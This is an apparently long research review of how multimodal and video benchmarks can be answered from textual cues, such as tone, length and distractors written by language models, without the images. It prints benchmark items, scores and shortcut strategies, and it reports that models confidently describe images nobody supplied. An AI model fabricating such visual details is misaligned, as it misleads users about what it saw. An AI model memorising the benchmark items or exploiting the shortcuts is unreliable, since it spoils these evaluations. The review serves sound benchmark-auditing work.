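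The independence assumption matters. If the three distractors in each item always shared the same tone, with the overall proportions unchanged, the rule would be right in the 51% of items where the correct option is more positive and in a quarter of the ties, giving an accuracy of 58.6%. In Social-IQ one student wrote two of the three incorrect answers to each question, so the distractors probably resemble each other to some extent.

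With the invented shares, the rule that calls only negative answers false scores 65.0% in the true/false format. This is close to the real classifier's 66.7%, so the shares are plausible. If the real shares are similar, choosing the most positive of four options may well have beaten the best system in the original paper, which scored 34.14% using video, sound and transcript.

A difference in average tone can also be converted into an accuracy. With positive scored as +1 and negative as −1, the invented correct options average +0.3 and the distractors −0.2. Dividing this difference of 0.5 by the standard deviation of individual scores gives a Cohen's *d* of about 0.63. If the tone scores follow normal distributions of equal width, the more positive of two options is correct with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d* of 0.63 gives 67%, close to the exact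 66%. A *d* of 0.2 gives 56%, and a *d* of 0.1, the largest difference between correct and question-switching answers in SocialIQA, gives 53%.

### Whether the two classifiers use the same cue

The sentiment classifier scores 66.7% and the trained answer-only classifier 68.65%. Gat and colleagues treat this similarity as support for their view that models can succeed from the answers alone because of the annotators' sentiment bias. That is a reasonable guess, but similar accuracies don't show that two classifiers use the same cue. With these scores, the two could agree on anywhere from 35% to 98% of the answers. The answer-only classifier might instead have learned that true answers contain more detail or more pronouns.

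Social-IQ's answers probably contain cues other than sentiment. When Guo and colleagues trained a small language model on the options alone, it chose the right one every time, which no rule based on sentiment could do. Some questions also call for answers that all have the same sentiment. In one example from Zadeh and colleagues, the question is why a woman seems so overwhelmed. The answers are that a small problem became a huge one, that she has too much on her plate, that the men are insulting her, and that both men seem to be ignoring her. All four are negative, so a sentiment classifier could not tell which is right.

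A simple check would be to group the test answers by tone and measure the answer-only classifier's accuracy in each group. With the invented shares, 73% of the positive answers are true, 57% of the neutral ones and 37% of the negative ones. A classifier that used only tone could score at most 73%, 57% and 63% in the three groups, by calling positive and neutral answers true and negative answers false. If the answer-only classifier scored 70% on neutral answers, it would have to be using something besides tone.

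Balancing the data for tone and testing again would be more decisive. One could pair each correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same question that has the same tone, and confirm that the sentiment classifier falls to 50% on these pairs. The answer-only classifier could then be retrained on them. If it also fell to about 50%, tone would account for its success, but if it stayed well above 50%, it would be using other cues. Balancing discards many answers, and a classifier with less training data does worse anyway, so the result should be compared with that of a classifier trained on an equally small set of randomly chosen pairs. The test should also use more than one sentiment tool, because tools can disagree, as they did about the endings in the Story Cloze Test.

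Whether tone is the main cue matters a great deal for repairing Social-IQ. If it is, rewriting the distractors in a more cheerful tone would remove most of the shortcut. Otherwise, a more sophisticated classifier would still score about as well as before. In either case, a high score doesn't prove social understanding, because the video isn't needed to get one.

### Emotional tone in Social-IQ 2.0

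The successor benchmark, Social-IQ 2.0, was released in 2023 for a competition. According to CMU MultiComp Lab's *Social-IQ 2.0 Challenge @ ICCV 2023* (2023), its minute-long clips come from YouTube, films and inside cars, and each question has one correct option and three incorrect ones. Guo and colleagues note that nearly half of the videos overlap with the first version but almost all of the questions and answers are new. The sentiment result for the old answers therefore does not apply to the new ones, which would have to be measured separately.

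The reported bias towards sadness was measured in the faces on screen, not in the wording of the options. *Listen Then See* (Agrawal, Samudio Lezcano and colleagues, 2024) found it by running DeepFace, a program that labels the emotion in a face, over the videos. If the correct answers follow the faces, they should be gloomier than the old ones. Whether that creates a cue depends on the distractors. If writers make distractors by reversing the mood of a sad answer, the distractors will be cheerful and the gloomiest option will be the best guess.

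Two items that Agrawal and colleagues print fit this pattern. In one, the correct answer is that a man feels remorseful because he is apologising, and the distractors are that he is indifferent, that he believes his work is correct and that he stands by his actions. In the other, the correct answer is that a woman is stressed by a lot of uncertainty, and the distractors are that she is excited about a move, stressed by lack of sleep and worried about lack of support. Picking the most positive option gives the wrong answer on both, but two examples can't establish a trend.

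*Leveraging LLMs with Iterative Loop Structure for Enhanced Social Intelligence* (Mori, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Baijun Xie and Chung Hyuk Park, who found only about a 25% chance that the correct option's emotion is missing from the other three. If three equally common tones were assigned to the options at random, the chance would be about 30%, so there is no sign that the correct option usually stands alone in its emotion. There could still be an imbalance in one direction, because a correct option can share its emotion with one distractor while the other two are consistently more negative or more positive. Xie and Park's own model, which learns from the emotions in questions and options as well as from the video, scored 74.35%. Mori and colleagues observe that it often fails when the type of emotion is not enough to justify an answer.

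### How far Social-IQ 2.0 depends on the video

The video matters a lot when people answer the questions. Mori and colleagues sampled 1,297 questions about 200 videos. One group of three annotators answered them from the videos, and another group of three answered from transcripts alone. Annotators could call a question unanswerable.

| What people received | Correct | Wrong | "Unanswerable" | Correct, of all questions |
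|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 488 | 146 | 663 | 37.63% |
| Video | 997 | 178 | 122 | 76.87% |

Part of the gap arises because people could decline to answer. If each group had guessed at random on the questions it declined, the expected scores would be about 50% and 79%, still 29 points apart. Even with the video, people scored well below the 95.08% on the original benchmark, though that figure comes from the binary form. Mori and colleagues found that some questions had options whose meanings were hard to tell apart, or no suitable option.

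Agrawal and colleagues also had four annotators answer questions about 100 videos and note whether they needed the video. The team concluded that most questions do need it, but its figures don't fully support this. They measure how often the annotators agreed about using the video, with all four agreeing in 52.2% of cases, and that agreement could include cases where they found the video unnecessary.

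Trained models can manage without it. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned FrozenBiLM, a language model with an added video input, on Social-IQ 2.0 and then degraded its inputs one at a time. They did the same with their own model, which focuses on the moments when somebody is speaking and combines those frames with the spoken words.

| Input at test time | FrozenBiLM | Model from *Listen Then See* |
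|---|---|---|
| Everything intact | 78.17% | 82.06% |
| Faces obscured | 76.57% | 78.97% |
| Video blank | 78.40% | 76.34% |
| Transcript replaced by the word "gibberish" | 74.29% | 76.68% |

With a blank video, FrozenBiLM answered two more of the 876 questions correctly than with the original, while the new model's accuracy fell by 5.72 points. Agrawal and colleagues present this drop as evidence that the new model makes better use of the video. That is partly right, since it is 3.89 points more accurate than FrozenBiLM with all inputs intact. But it is also about two points less accurate than FrozenBiLM when the video is blank, which makes it look more dependent on vision without making it better at the task.

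Other researchers found the same pattern with different models. Guo and colleagues report that a small language model scored 63.35% from the options alone and 62.28% with the question and video added. In *VEGAS*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2025) found that visual input lowered their baseline's score by 0.43% but raised their own model's score by 9.28%. Their model selects frames relevant to the question, whereas earlier models sampled frames at regular intervals, and it is also trained on emotion recognition.

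People who watched the videos answered 76.87% of questions correctly, and a language model given a blank video answered 78.40% correctly. The two samples of questions differ, partly because some of the YouTube videos have since disappeared, so the closeness of the two scores is a coincidence. Still, people without the video declined to answer half the questions, while a model without it did about as well as people who had it. The model must be using regularities in the text that people either did not notice or would not trust. Tone may be one of them, but these tests can't isolate its effect because they keep the question and usually the transcript.

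The problem varies considerably between two newer benchmarks of social videos. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a Qwen model scored 64.04% from the question and options alone and 76.54% with the video and transcript added. A MiniCPM model scored 57.22% and 69.65%. In *SIV-Bench* (2025), five models that received only the question and its five options scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. Writers can evidently ask about social situations without giving away the answers to a model that hasn't been trained on the questions. Training a model on the benchmark's own items is a harder test, and it exposed the answers in Social-IQ most completely.

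## Textual cues in distractors written by language models

Fifty students needed 14 months to write and check the items in Social-IQ. Makers of newer benchmarks often have a language model write the wrong answers instead, at almost no cost. In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) spent a total of $8.75 to have a model write 128 candidate distractors for every question in two visual benchmarks. Piercy and colleagues observe that video research relies heavily on AI-written distractors because complex video questions in other formats are expensive to produce.

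Distractors written by language models still contain cues, some of them too faint for a person reading a sample to notice, even though they lack the careless options, such as "She is hungry", that tired human writers produce. In one study, a small model learned to answer such items from the text alone almost as well as it did with the video.

### How a model comes to write the wrong answers

Researchers usually start with a question and its correct answer, which may come from a person, an older dataset or a label. They put both into a prompt, sometimes with the image or a description of it, and ask a model for plausible wrong answers. A program then shuffles these with the correct answer.

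A prompt for generating distractors can be very short. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, use this one as a baseline: "Please generate 3 distractors given the question, answer, and image." Other researchers write prompts meant to prevent cues. *Keep It in Mind* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about first-person video, uses a prompt that requires distractors to match the correct answer's tone, length and sentence pattern, and rules out hedges such as "probably".

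### Where the cues come from

Cues can arise when the correct answer and the distractors come from different sources. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared distractors that several language models wrote for the same questions and found that they resembled one another but not distractors written by people. A correct answer written by a person may therefore stand out among three distractors written by a model, although the paper compared only wrong answers.

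Another source is editing. A model that has the correct answer in its prompt can make a distractor by changing one detail of it. Suppose the correct option is "She pours the milk slowly with her left hand", and the distractors are:

- She pours the milk quickly with her left hand.
- She pours the milk slowly with her right hand.
- She pours the water slowly with her left hand.

The correct option contains milk, "slowly" and the left hand, and each distractor changes a different one of these details. Each distractor therefore differs from the correct option in one detail and from the other two distractors in two. Added up, the correct option has three differences from the other options, while each distractor has five. With distractors built this way, choosing the option closest to the others always gives the correct answer, without the video or the question. The cue disappears if every distractor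 changes the same detail, for example by naming a different liquid, because all the options are then equally far apart.

Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) noticed this problem while building *TemporalBench*, a benchmark of detailed video descriptions. People wrote the correct descriptions, and three language models made the wrong ones by altering words or swapping the order of events. Without the video, GPT-4o picked the central description in 66.4% of cases. To fix this, they paired the correct description with each wrong one separately, so that neither option was central, and gave credit only if the model got every pair right. With three distractors, the chance of guessing every pair correctly falls to 12.5%.

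Correct answers and distractors can also differ in length, detail and hedging. Writers tend to qualify a correct answer to keep it true, while overstatement is an easy way to make a distractor false. Wang and colleagues' checklist of such cues for medical questions includes a correct option that is much longer than the others, one that is more precise about anatomy or severity, and words like "always" or "never" that appear only in distractors.

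Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, counted some of these cues in a text benchmark of 505 four-option questions written by GPT-5.2. The correct answer was the single longest option in over 55% of questions, compared with an expected 25%. Correct answers averaged 86.6 characters and distractors 69.8. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in distractors, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct answers. The prompt had specified options of balanced length, but the correct answer was the longest in two of its three sample questions.

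Ermilov lengthened 136 distractors, added "may" to 13 of them and replaced "always" with words such as "invariably". The correct answer is now the longest in 43.2% of questions, and the replacements for "always" still occur only in distractors. Choosing the longest option would therefore score 18 points above chance, although, as Ermilov points out, it would fail more often than it succeeds.

Models differ in how strongly they favour long options, which casts doubt on Ermilov's argument that the remaining cues help all models equally and so leave comparisons between them valid. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite the options of questions about photographs of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food, so that the correct option was longer than the distractors, shorter, or about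 the same length. On the bird photographs, with the species named in the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2 points higher when the correct option was long than when it was short. The difference was 15.5 points for GPT-4o and 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of that difference may be legitimate, because a long correct option gives a model more details to check against the photograph. A cleaner comparison keeps the correct option short and lengthens only the distractors. On the bird questions without species names, GPT-4o's accuracy then fell from 62.8% to 45.2%. Longer distractors contain more details that don't match the bird, so they ought to be easier to reject. Across all the models and subjects, making only the correct option short lowered accuracy by 2 to 38 points compared with uniformly long options. Blurring the photographs strengthened the preference for long options.

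No one appears to have measured sentiment separately in model-written options. Doing so would take little work, because the ready-made sentiment classifier that Gat and colleagues applied to Social-IQ could be run on the correct answers and the distractors. The result probably depends on the prompt. In *Keep It in Mind*, the model writes the wrong option for a two-option question by reversing the correct one, so that "yes, you can" becomes "no, you can't". The two options match in style, but reversing the mood of mostly happy answers in this way would recreate the imbalance from the birthday example.

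### The driving study

The most thorough test of model-written distractors in a visual task is *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the self-driving company Zoox. It started with 59,940 ten-second clips showing traffic from above. Each clip was labelled with what one selected road user was doing, such as turning, reversing or changing lanes, or with "agent not visible" if that road user could not be seen.

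Gemini 2.5 wrote the items in two steps. It first turned each label into a question and a correct answer in ordinary language, with instructions to add nothing beyond the label. It then received the clip, the question and the correct answer, and wrote three wrong descriptions of the manoeuvre.

The result passed the usual checks. The correct answer was equally likely to be in any position, and the researchers found no giveaways, such as odd lengths or jargon, in a random sample of items. Expert labellers who watched the clips answered 88.7% of 360 sampled items correctly.

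Kulgod and colleagues then ran two kinds of blind test. In the zero-shot test, existing models answered with no training on the items. In the other, they trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the items with their videos, then blanked out the video when testing it on 1,796 held-out items. They repeated both tests on a repaired version of the data, in which the distractors came from other items' correct answers.

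| Model and condition | Model-written distractors | Distractors from other items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained, no video | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained, no video | 32.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained, no video | 29.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untrained, blank video* | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, trained, blank video* | 91.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, trained, with video | 93.8% | 75.7% |

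*\* Only items without an "agent not visible" option.*

On the model-written distractors, the untrained models in the first three rows scored 4.6 to 13.1 points above the 25% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the data, scored highest. It may recognise its own habits of phrasing, or it may be the strongest of the three models.

Training had a far larger effect. With a blank video, Qwen2-VL-2B scored slightly below chance before training and 91.9% on the same items afterward, which was higher than the experts' score on their sample with the video.

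The asterisked rows leave out items with an "agent not visible" option, because that is a sensible answer to a blank video. When that option was wrong, the trained model still chose the correct answer 64.7% of the time, relying on the wording rather than the blank video.

### What the small model may have learned

Kulgod and colleagues don't identify the cue, but their two-step method suggests one. They instructed Gemini to restate one of about a dozen labels when writing each correct answer, but they describe no such restriction for the distractors, which could use any plausible-sounding phrasing. A model that sees some 58,000 of these items could learn the limited wording of the correct answers. A person who reads a few dozen would probably miss the pattern, since every option is a reasonable description of a vehicle.

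A model that hasn't been trained on a dataset can rely only on general biases, such as a tendency to choose longer or more careful options. Training also teaches it which phrasings are right in that dataset. A low zero-shot score without the video therefore shows only that existing models don't already exploit the cues.

Researchers still rely on the zero-shot test. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of online tutoring videos, two models scored 29.2% to 29.7% when given only the question and options, and 55.9% to 59.7% when also given video and speech. *VIRA-Bench* treats the low scores as evidence that cues in the questions don't explain the results. That conclusion is reasonable for the models tested, but Qwen2-VL-2B would have passed the same test on the driving items before its training.

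The difference matters most when people train on data from the same pipeline as the test. Kulgod and colleagues wanted items for both training and evaluation, so a flawed set could have left them with a model that scored 93.8% but had learned very little about traffic.

### The repair and what remained

Kulgod and colleagues repaired the data by replacing only the distractors. For each item, they picked three other labels and for each label took the correct answer from an item that had it, changing the name of the road user to fit the question. Every option is now a label restated in the same writing step, so that step's style no longer marks the correct one. Reusing correct answers as distractors is an older method with problems of its own, but it suits this task well because the labels are clearly distinct.

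The trained model's accuracy with a blank video fell from 91.9% to 27.9%. Its accuracy with the real video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%, presumably because it now had to use the clips. The researchers had frozen the parts of the model that process images. Training those parts as well raised accuracy with the real video to 88.1%.

Kulgod and colleagues also tried a training schedule that hides the options from many items at first, so that the model has to write the answer itself, and gradually brings them back. Combined with training the whole model, this raised accuracy with the video to 92.1%. They say the schedule also makes the model less sensitive to removal of the video, but the blank-video scores don't show less reliance on text. With the schedule, they rose from 27.9% to 30.4% when the image parts were frozen, and from 29.5% to 29.9% when they were not.

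All four scores are a little above 25%. If the researchers drew the three distractor labels evenly from the rest, about 1,100 test items had no "not visible" option, which gives a sampling margin of about 2.6 points. Some cue probably remains, but it is much smaller than the original.

The untrained models scored below chance on the repaired items, at 19.9% to 21.4%. Kulgod and colleagues call this close to random guessing, but with 1,796 test items the margin of error is only about two points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap.

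The "not visible" option offers a better one. It is the correct answer in 18.8% of the data, about three times as often as any other label. Untrained models seem reluctant to choose it, and Qwen2-VL-2B picked it in only 12.9% of the repaired items where it was correct, even with a blank video. Suppose a model never picks it and otherwise guesses. With evenly drawn distractor labels, the results would be:

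| Items | Share of test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Not visible" is correct | 18.8% | 0% |
| "Not visible" is a distractor | 20.3% | 33.3% |
| "Not visible" is absent | 60.9% | 25% |

The average is 22%, which accounts for more than half the shortfall. On the same assumption, "not visible" is correct in 48% of the items that offer it. A system that always chose it when available, and guessed otherwise, would score 34%. The repaired data may therefore contain a cue worth nine points that untrained models use in the wrong direction. A score below chance can mean that the models prefer options that are less often correct, so it isn't a sign of especially clean data.

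The study by Kulgod and colleagues is limited to one small model trained on one task. They acknowledge that Gemini may have had little exposure to traffic filmed from above, which could have made its distractors unusually formulaic. The options in a benchmark of everyday scenes might give away the answer less often. They also suggest comparing word frequencies and the similarity of options before training a model, which might have found the cue with less work.

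### AutoConverter and harder distractors

Another way to improve model-written distractors is to make them more tempting. Zhang, Su and colleagues built AutoConverter, which turns open questions about images into four-option items by giving GPT-4o several roles:

1. **Proposers** write candidate distractors, each based on one kind of mistake: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or being misled by the question.
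2. A **reviewer** comments on how plausible and difficult each candidate is, and the proposers revise them.
3. A **selector** picks the three most challenging.
4. An **evaluator** rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that the item has only one correct answer. If the rating is below 4, a **refiner** changes the distractors, for up to three rounds.

For a geometry question whose answer is a radius of 8.5, the short prompt produced the distractors 7.5, 12 and 10, while AutoConverter produced 23, 17 and 9.5. A person would get 23 by adding two sides of the triangle and 17 by confusing the radius with the diameter.

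To see what each role contributes, Zhang, Su and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested four vision models on questions from MMMU, the set of exam-style questions. These are some of the results:

| Distractors | Rated correctness (1 to 5) | Average accuracy of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.59 | 41.8% |
| Short prompt | 4.59 | 46.0% |
| AutoConverter | 4.69 | 40.7% |
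| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 4.64 | 42.7% |
| AutoConverter without the evaluator and refiner | 4.28 | 37.8% |

AutoConverter's items are harder than those from the short prompt and slightly harder than the human-written ones. Removing the final check (last row) makes the items harder still, but probably because more of them have a second defensible answer, so difficulty can be a misleading measure of quality.

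Harder distractors don't necessarily have fewer textual cues. The four models saw the images, so their lower accuracy could mean that the wrong answers are more plausible given the image, that the wording contains fewer cues, or both. The proposers' prompts warn against distractors that are wordier than the correct answer, which should reduce length cues. But the correct answer comes from the original dataset and all three distractors come from GPT-4o, so a trained model might be able to tell the two sources apart, as it could with the driving data.

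One question in VMCBench, a 9,018-question benchmark made with AutoConverter, shows how the text of the options could hint at the answer. It asks who wrote the book on a pictured cover. The options are John D. Smith, Michael A. Johnson, Emily J. Brown and Ruth E. McCall BS MT(ASCP). The last is correct, and it is the only one with professional credentials or an unusual surname.

Another question asks for the title of a test-preparation book. The correct answer is "Cracking the PSAT/NMSQT, 2013 Edition (College Test Preparation)". The distractors change "Cracking" to "Crushing", the exam to the SAT, or the year to 2014, with small differences elsewhere. Choosing the most common version of each part of the title gives the correct answer. Two items are too few to estimate how common such cues are in the benchmark, but they show that GPT-4o's selection and review can miss them.

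Zhang, Su and colleagues also checked whether using GPT-4o to write the distractors gives some models an advantage. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write distractors too, and ranked 18 models on each version. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90, so a large advantage for particular models is unlikely. However, the rankings would not change if a cue raised every model's score by ten points, or if the model that wrote the options gained slightly.

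Zhang, Li and Fernando generated 128 candidate distractors per question, and a program chose ones that matched the image well. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B saw only the video and options from NExT-QA, a five-option benchmark, the new distractors lowered its accuracy from 62.3% to 25.6%, against a chance level of 20%. This is some indirect evidence that the wording alone doesn't give the answer to models that haven't trained on the new options, since they would probably have scored higher if it did. The result doesn't rule out cues that a model would learn from such training, which is how the driving data failed.

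## How well models score on visual benchmarks without the images

In the driving study, models could infer the answer from the wording only after training on the items. Most people who use a benchmark test a finished model without that training, so they need to know how well such a model can score without the images. Several groups measured this in 2026, one of them on more than a hundred benchmarks. Their figures are mostly minimums, since a model trained on the items could score higher.

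### The Video-Index audit

Song and colleagues counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years and audited 115 of those with public data, all multiple-choice, in English and answerable without sound. They sampled about 300 questions from each. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash usually answered with 32 frames of the video, and its accuracy is the benchmark's reference score.

The researchers then looked for simpler ways to get that score. They use the term "attacker" for a model or simple rule that answers with part of the item missing, and they sort attackers into five levels, each with more information than the one before.

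| Level | What the attackers can use | Benchmarks that first break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The options, or only the most common answer position | 17 |
| Text | The question as well | 13 |
| Pool | Other items from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | – | 38 |

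A benchmark's exploitability at a given level is the accuracy of the best attacker at or below that level, minus chance. The benchmark breaks at the first level where that attacker comes within five points of the reference score. For example, if the reference model scores 70% on a four-option benchmark, an attacker that scores 66% is 41 points above chance and breaks the benchmark. An attacker that scores 50% doesn't break it, even though that is twice chance.

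By this rule, 35 of the 115 benchmarks count as broken by models that see no frames. On many others, models need very little of the video. On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran both order tests, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled.

### What the options alone give away

There are two attackers at the options level. One always picks the most frequent answer position, and the other, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reads the options without the question. The better of the two beat chance by up to 63 points, and its gain over chance was statistically significant on 78 benchmarks.

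ExAct, which tests whether a model can judge a physical skill as an expert would, is one of the 17 benchmarks on which models can score well without the images. Without the video, Claude Opus 5 answered 240 of 300 sampled items correctly (80%), compared with 20% by chance and 69% for the reference model with the video. In one item, the five options are comments on a basketball shot. Four advise "the player" and explain why the advice would help. The correct one, which Claude Opus 5 picked, tells "the participant" to snap the wrist down and gives no reason. It is also the shortest, so choosing the longest option would have missed it.

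Song and colleagues point to the wording, but a basketball coach could pick the same option because the others recommend stiff fingers and an elbow held away from the body, which is bad advice.

Whether a benchmark breaks also doesn't reliably show whether it contains cues. VideoMathQA breaks at the options level, but chance there is 45% and the reference model scored only 52%. An attacker can break it by scoring about 47%, and that two-point margin over chance is smaller than the sampling error. Song and colleagues note that breaks from options are especially common where the reference model is near chance. GUI-World, a benchmark about software interfaces, counts as unbroken because the reference score is 92%, even though a model given only the question and options scored 81% against a chance level of 25%.

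The count of 78 is therefore a better estimate of how many benchmarks have informative options, while the count of 17 is a better estimate of how many have a score that a model can nearly match from the options alone. The count of 17 depends on the reference model. With Claude Opus 5 as both attacker and reference, 13 benchmarks break on options and 31 break before any video is shown.

### Newer benchmarks and question text

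Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before any video was given, compared with 19% of older ones. The difference comes from the text and pool levels, where 17 of the 89 newer benchmarks broke and one of the 26 older ones did. At the options level, about 15% of each group broke (13 newer benchmarks and four older ones).

Song and colleagues suggest that language models now write many questions and answers, which can make the answer recoverable from the text. This is plausible, but they compared benchmarks by release year, not by whether models wrote the items. With only 26 older benchmarks, chance could also produce a gap of this size fairly easily. If model-written distractors left conspicuous cues in the options, breaks at the options level should also have become more common, and they did not. Claude Opus 5 could still have missed cues like those in the driving data, because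 it was not trained on the items.

Some blind success is legitimate, since a benchmark of college subjects is supposed to reward knowledge. Song and colleagues therefore recounted using only the attacks relevant to what each benchmark tests. They excluded the blind models for the 32 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and the order attacks for benchmarks that don't test the timing of events. The number of benchmarks broken before any video was used fell from 35 to 29, while the number broken through their answer options stayed at 17.

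The level at which a benchmark breaks doesn't show which part of the text gives away the answer. MMR-V breaks at the text level. One of its questions asks for a suitable title for a video. Ten of the eleven options are generic, such as "Living Under the Social Lens", and the correct one is "Black Mirror - Social Credit System". Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 both chose it without seeing the video. The question text adds almost nothing, because only one option names a particular work.

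### The 840 items that resisted

Song and colleagues then tried to assemble a benchmark from items that the attackers could not answer. They screened 381,614 multiple-choice items with two small open Qwen3-VL models. They removed items that the larger model could answer from the options, from the question and options, or from a single frame, and items that the smaller model could answer from 32 frames, shuffled or in order. This eliminated 76% of the distinct questions, and 62,142 items remained after labelling.

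The last rule removes items for being easy rather than flawed, since a model that answers correctly from the frames in order is doing the task the benchmark is meant to test.

From the remaining items, they selected those on which even the most successful attacker had been furthest from the right answer. Claude Opus 5 then checked the marked answers against the frames and rejected 372 of the first 840 items. The frames contradicted the marked answer in 205 items, about a quarter of the 840. The other 167 rejected items either could not be verified on a short video or depended on a debatable definition. Items with wrong answer keys are very hard to guess, so selecting hard-to-guess items also picks up items with wrong keys.

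The released version of Video-Index contains 840 items from 76 benchmarks, with rejected items replaced by the next hardest that passed. The items are divided equally among four categories: perception; time; space and physics; and reasoning and knowledge. The average chance level is 29.7%.

| Who answered Video-Index | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, which did much of the screening | 1.4% | 9.5% |
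| Molmo2-8B, the best open model tested | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed set of frames | 21.3% | 56.8% |
| People | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools for inspecting the video | 18.7% | 79.3% |

Every blind score is below chance because the selection kept items where the natural guess is wrong. This creates a new cue. On a four-option item, someone could run Qwen3-VL-8B without the video, rule out its answer and guess among the other three. If the model is wrong 98.6% of the time, this strategy is right about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Song and colleagues leave the Qwen model out when they check whether Video-Index ranks models as other benchmarks do.

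### Six benchmarks without the video

Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six common video benchmarks with and without the video. Chance matters a great deal when interpreting their results. In the table, the simple rule is a program that reads only the text, and the last column compares the two margins over chance.

| Benchmark | Chance | Best simple rule | Without video | With video | Share of margin over chance kept |
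|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 45.5% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32.4% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30.4% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26.1% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12.2% |

Without the video, the model kept 51% of its full accuracy on average, but much of that comes from guessing. Subtracting chance accuracy from both scores lowers the figure to 29%.

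Wrong answer keys don't explain the scores models get without the images. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators check LVBench, and the answer key changed on 313 of the 1,530 answerable items. With the corrected key, accuracy without the images rose by about one point.

The grading program can affect a blind score more than the answer key does. QBench-Video's own scorer gave one blind run 17.3%, less than half the chance level, because it accepted only a bare letter and the model had written 562 of its 868 answers as a letter in parentheses. A more tolerant program gave the same run 50.8%, so the first figure would have wrongly suggested that the benchmark could not be guessed.

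Piercy and colleagues also report a "no question" condition, in which the model receives only the video and an instruction to reply with one letter. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of chance on all six benchmarks. This does not show that the options are free of cues, because the condition hides the options as well as the question. A model could beat chance only if the correct answers fell more often on certain letters and the model tended to pick those letters.

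The result shows that letter preferences don't explain the blind scores. Because the model never saw the options, the result doesn't show whether they contribute. It also doesn't show that the blind advantage comes from the question, although Piercy and colleagues write in their discussion that removing the question brings the advantage down to about chance.

The simple rules come closer to an options-only test. For each item, a program scores every option by one of five properties and picks the highest:

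- the number of words and phrases it shares with the question
- its length
- its shortness
- its similarity to the other options
- its difference from the other options

Only the first rule uses the question, so the other four measure surface cues in the answer options directly. The table gives the best of the five for each benchmark, which overstates how well the rules work, because nobody would know beforehand which one to use. Even if none of the five rules worked, the best of them would typically score two or three points above chance on Perception Test's 454 items, so the observed margin of 4.1 points is weak evidence of a cue. The margins on EgoSchema (9.7 points) and Video-MME v2 (7.1 points) are too large to result only from picking the best of five rules. Gemini beat the best rule on every benchmark, by 10.8 points on average, possibly by using world knowledge or cues that the rules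 don't cover.

### Option-delayed replay

Answer options can also help a model that has the video. Some systems work as agents on long videos, searching for a scene, inspecting some frames and deciding what to look at next. If an agent sees the options from the start, they may guide its search. For example, if the question is how a man with a present feels and the options are touched, angry, hateful and bored, the agent has only four emotions to look for.

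Piercy and colleagues devised option-delayed replay to find out whether options help during the search or only at the moment of choosing. It works in three steps:

1. The agent works on the question without the options, while a program records every step.
2. The program restores the recorded state at a chosen point, either halfway through or at the end, and adds the options.
3. From the halfway point, the agent continues its search with the options in view. From the end, it must choose an option immediately.

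In all 18 combinations of three agent systems and the six benchmarks, showing the options only at the end gave an accuracy within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score. Seeing the options earlier therefore added little, and most of their benefit came when the agent chose its answer. Revealing the options halfway did raise the share of next actions that searched for clips from 4.0% to 10.1%, and it lowered the share that inspected frames from 76.2% to 70.2%.

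The benefit of having answer options is clearest on EgoSchema, where one agent scored 81.0% when it had the options throughout and 80.8% when it saw them only at the end. When it answered in its own words, one language-model judge accepted only 18.2% of its answers and another accepted 24.2%. When a model that had not seen the video matched each free answer to the closest option, 72.8% of the choices were correct. An answer too vague or incomplete for a strict judge is often enough to identify the right option.

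Replay keeps the answer options from influencing an agent's search, but the agent still sees them at the last step and can prefer the longest or most positively worded one. Piercy and colleagues acknowledge that replay does not remove the cues a blind test exposes, so a replay score should be reported with a blind score. On EgoSchema, the same agent scored 44.4% without the video.

### Answers about images that do not exist

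Models may describe an image nobody supplied and give no sign of doubt, which Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call a "mirage" in their paper *Mirage*. They wrote visual questions in 20 categories and gave them without images to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

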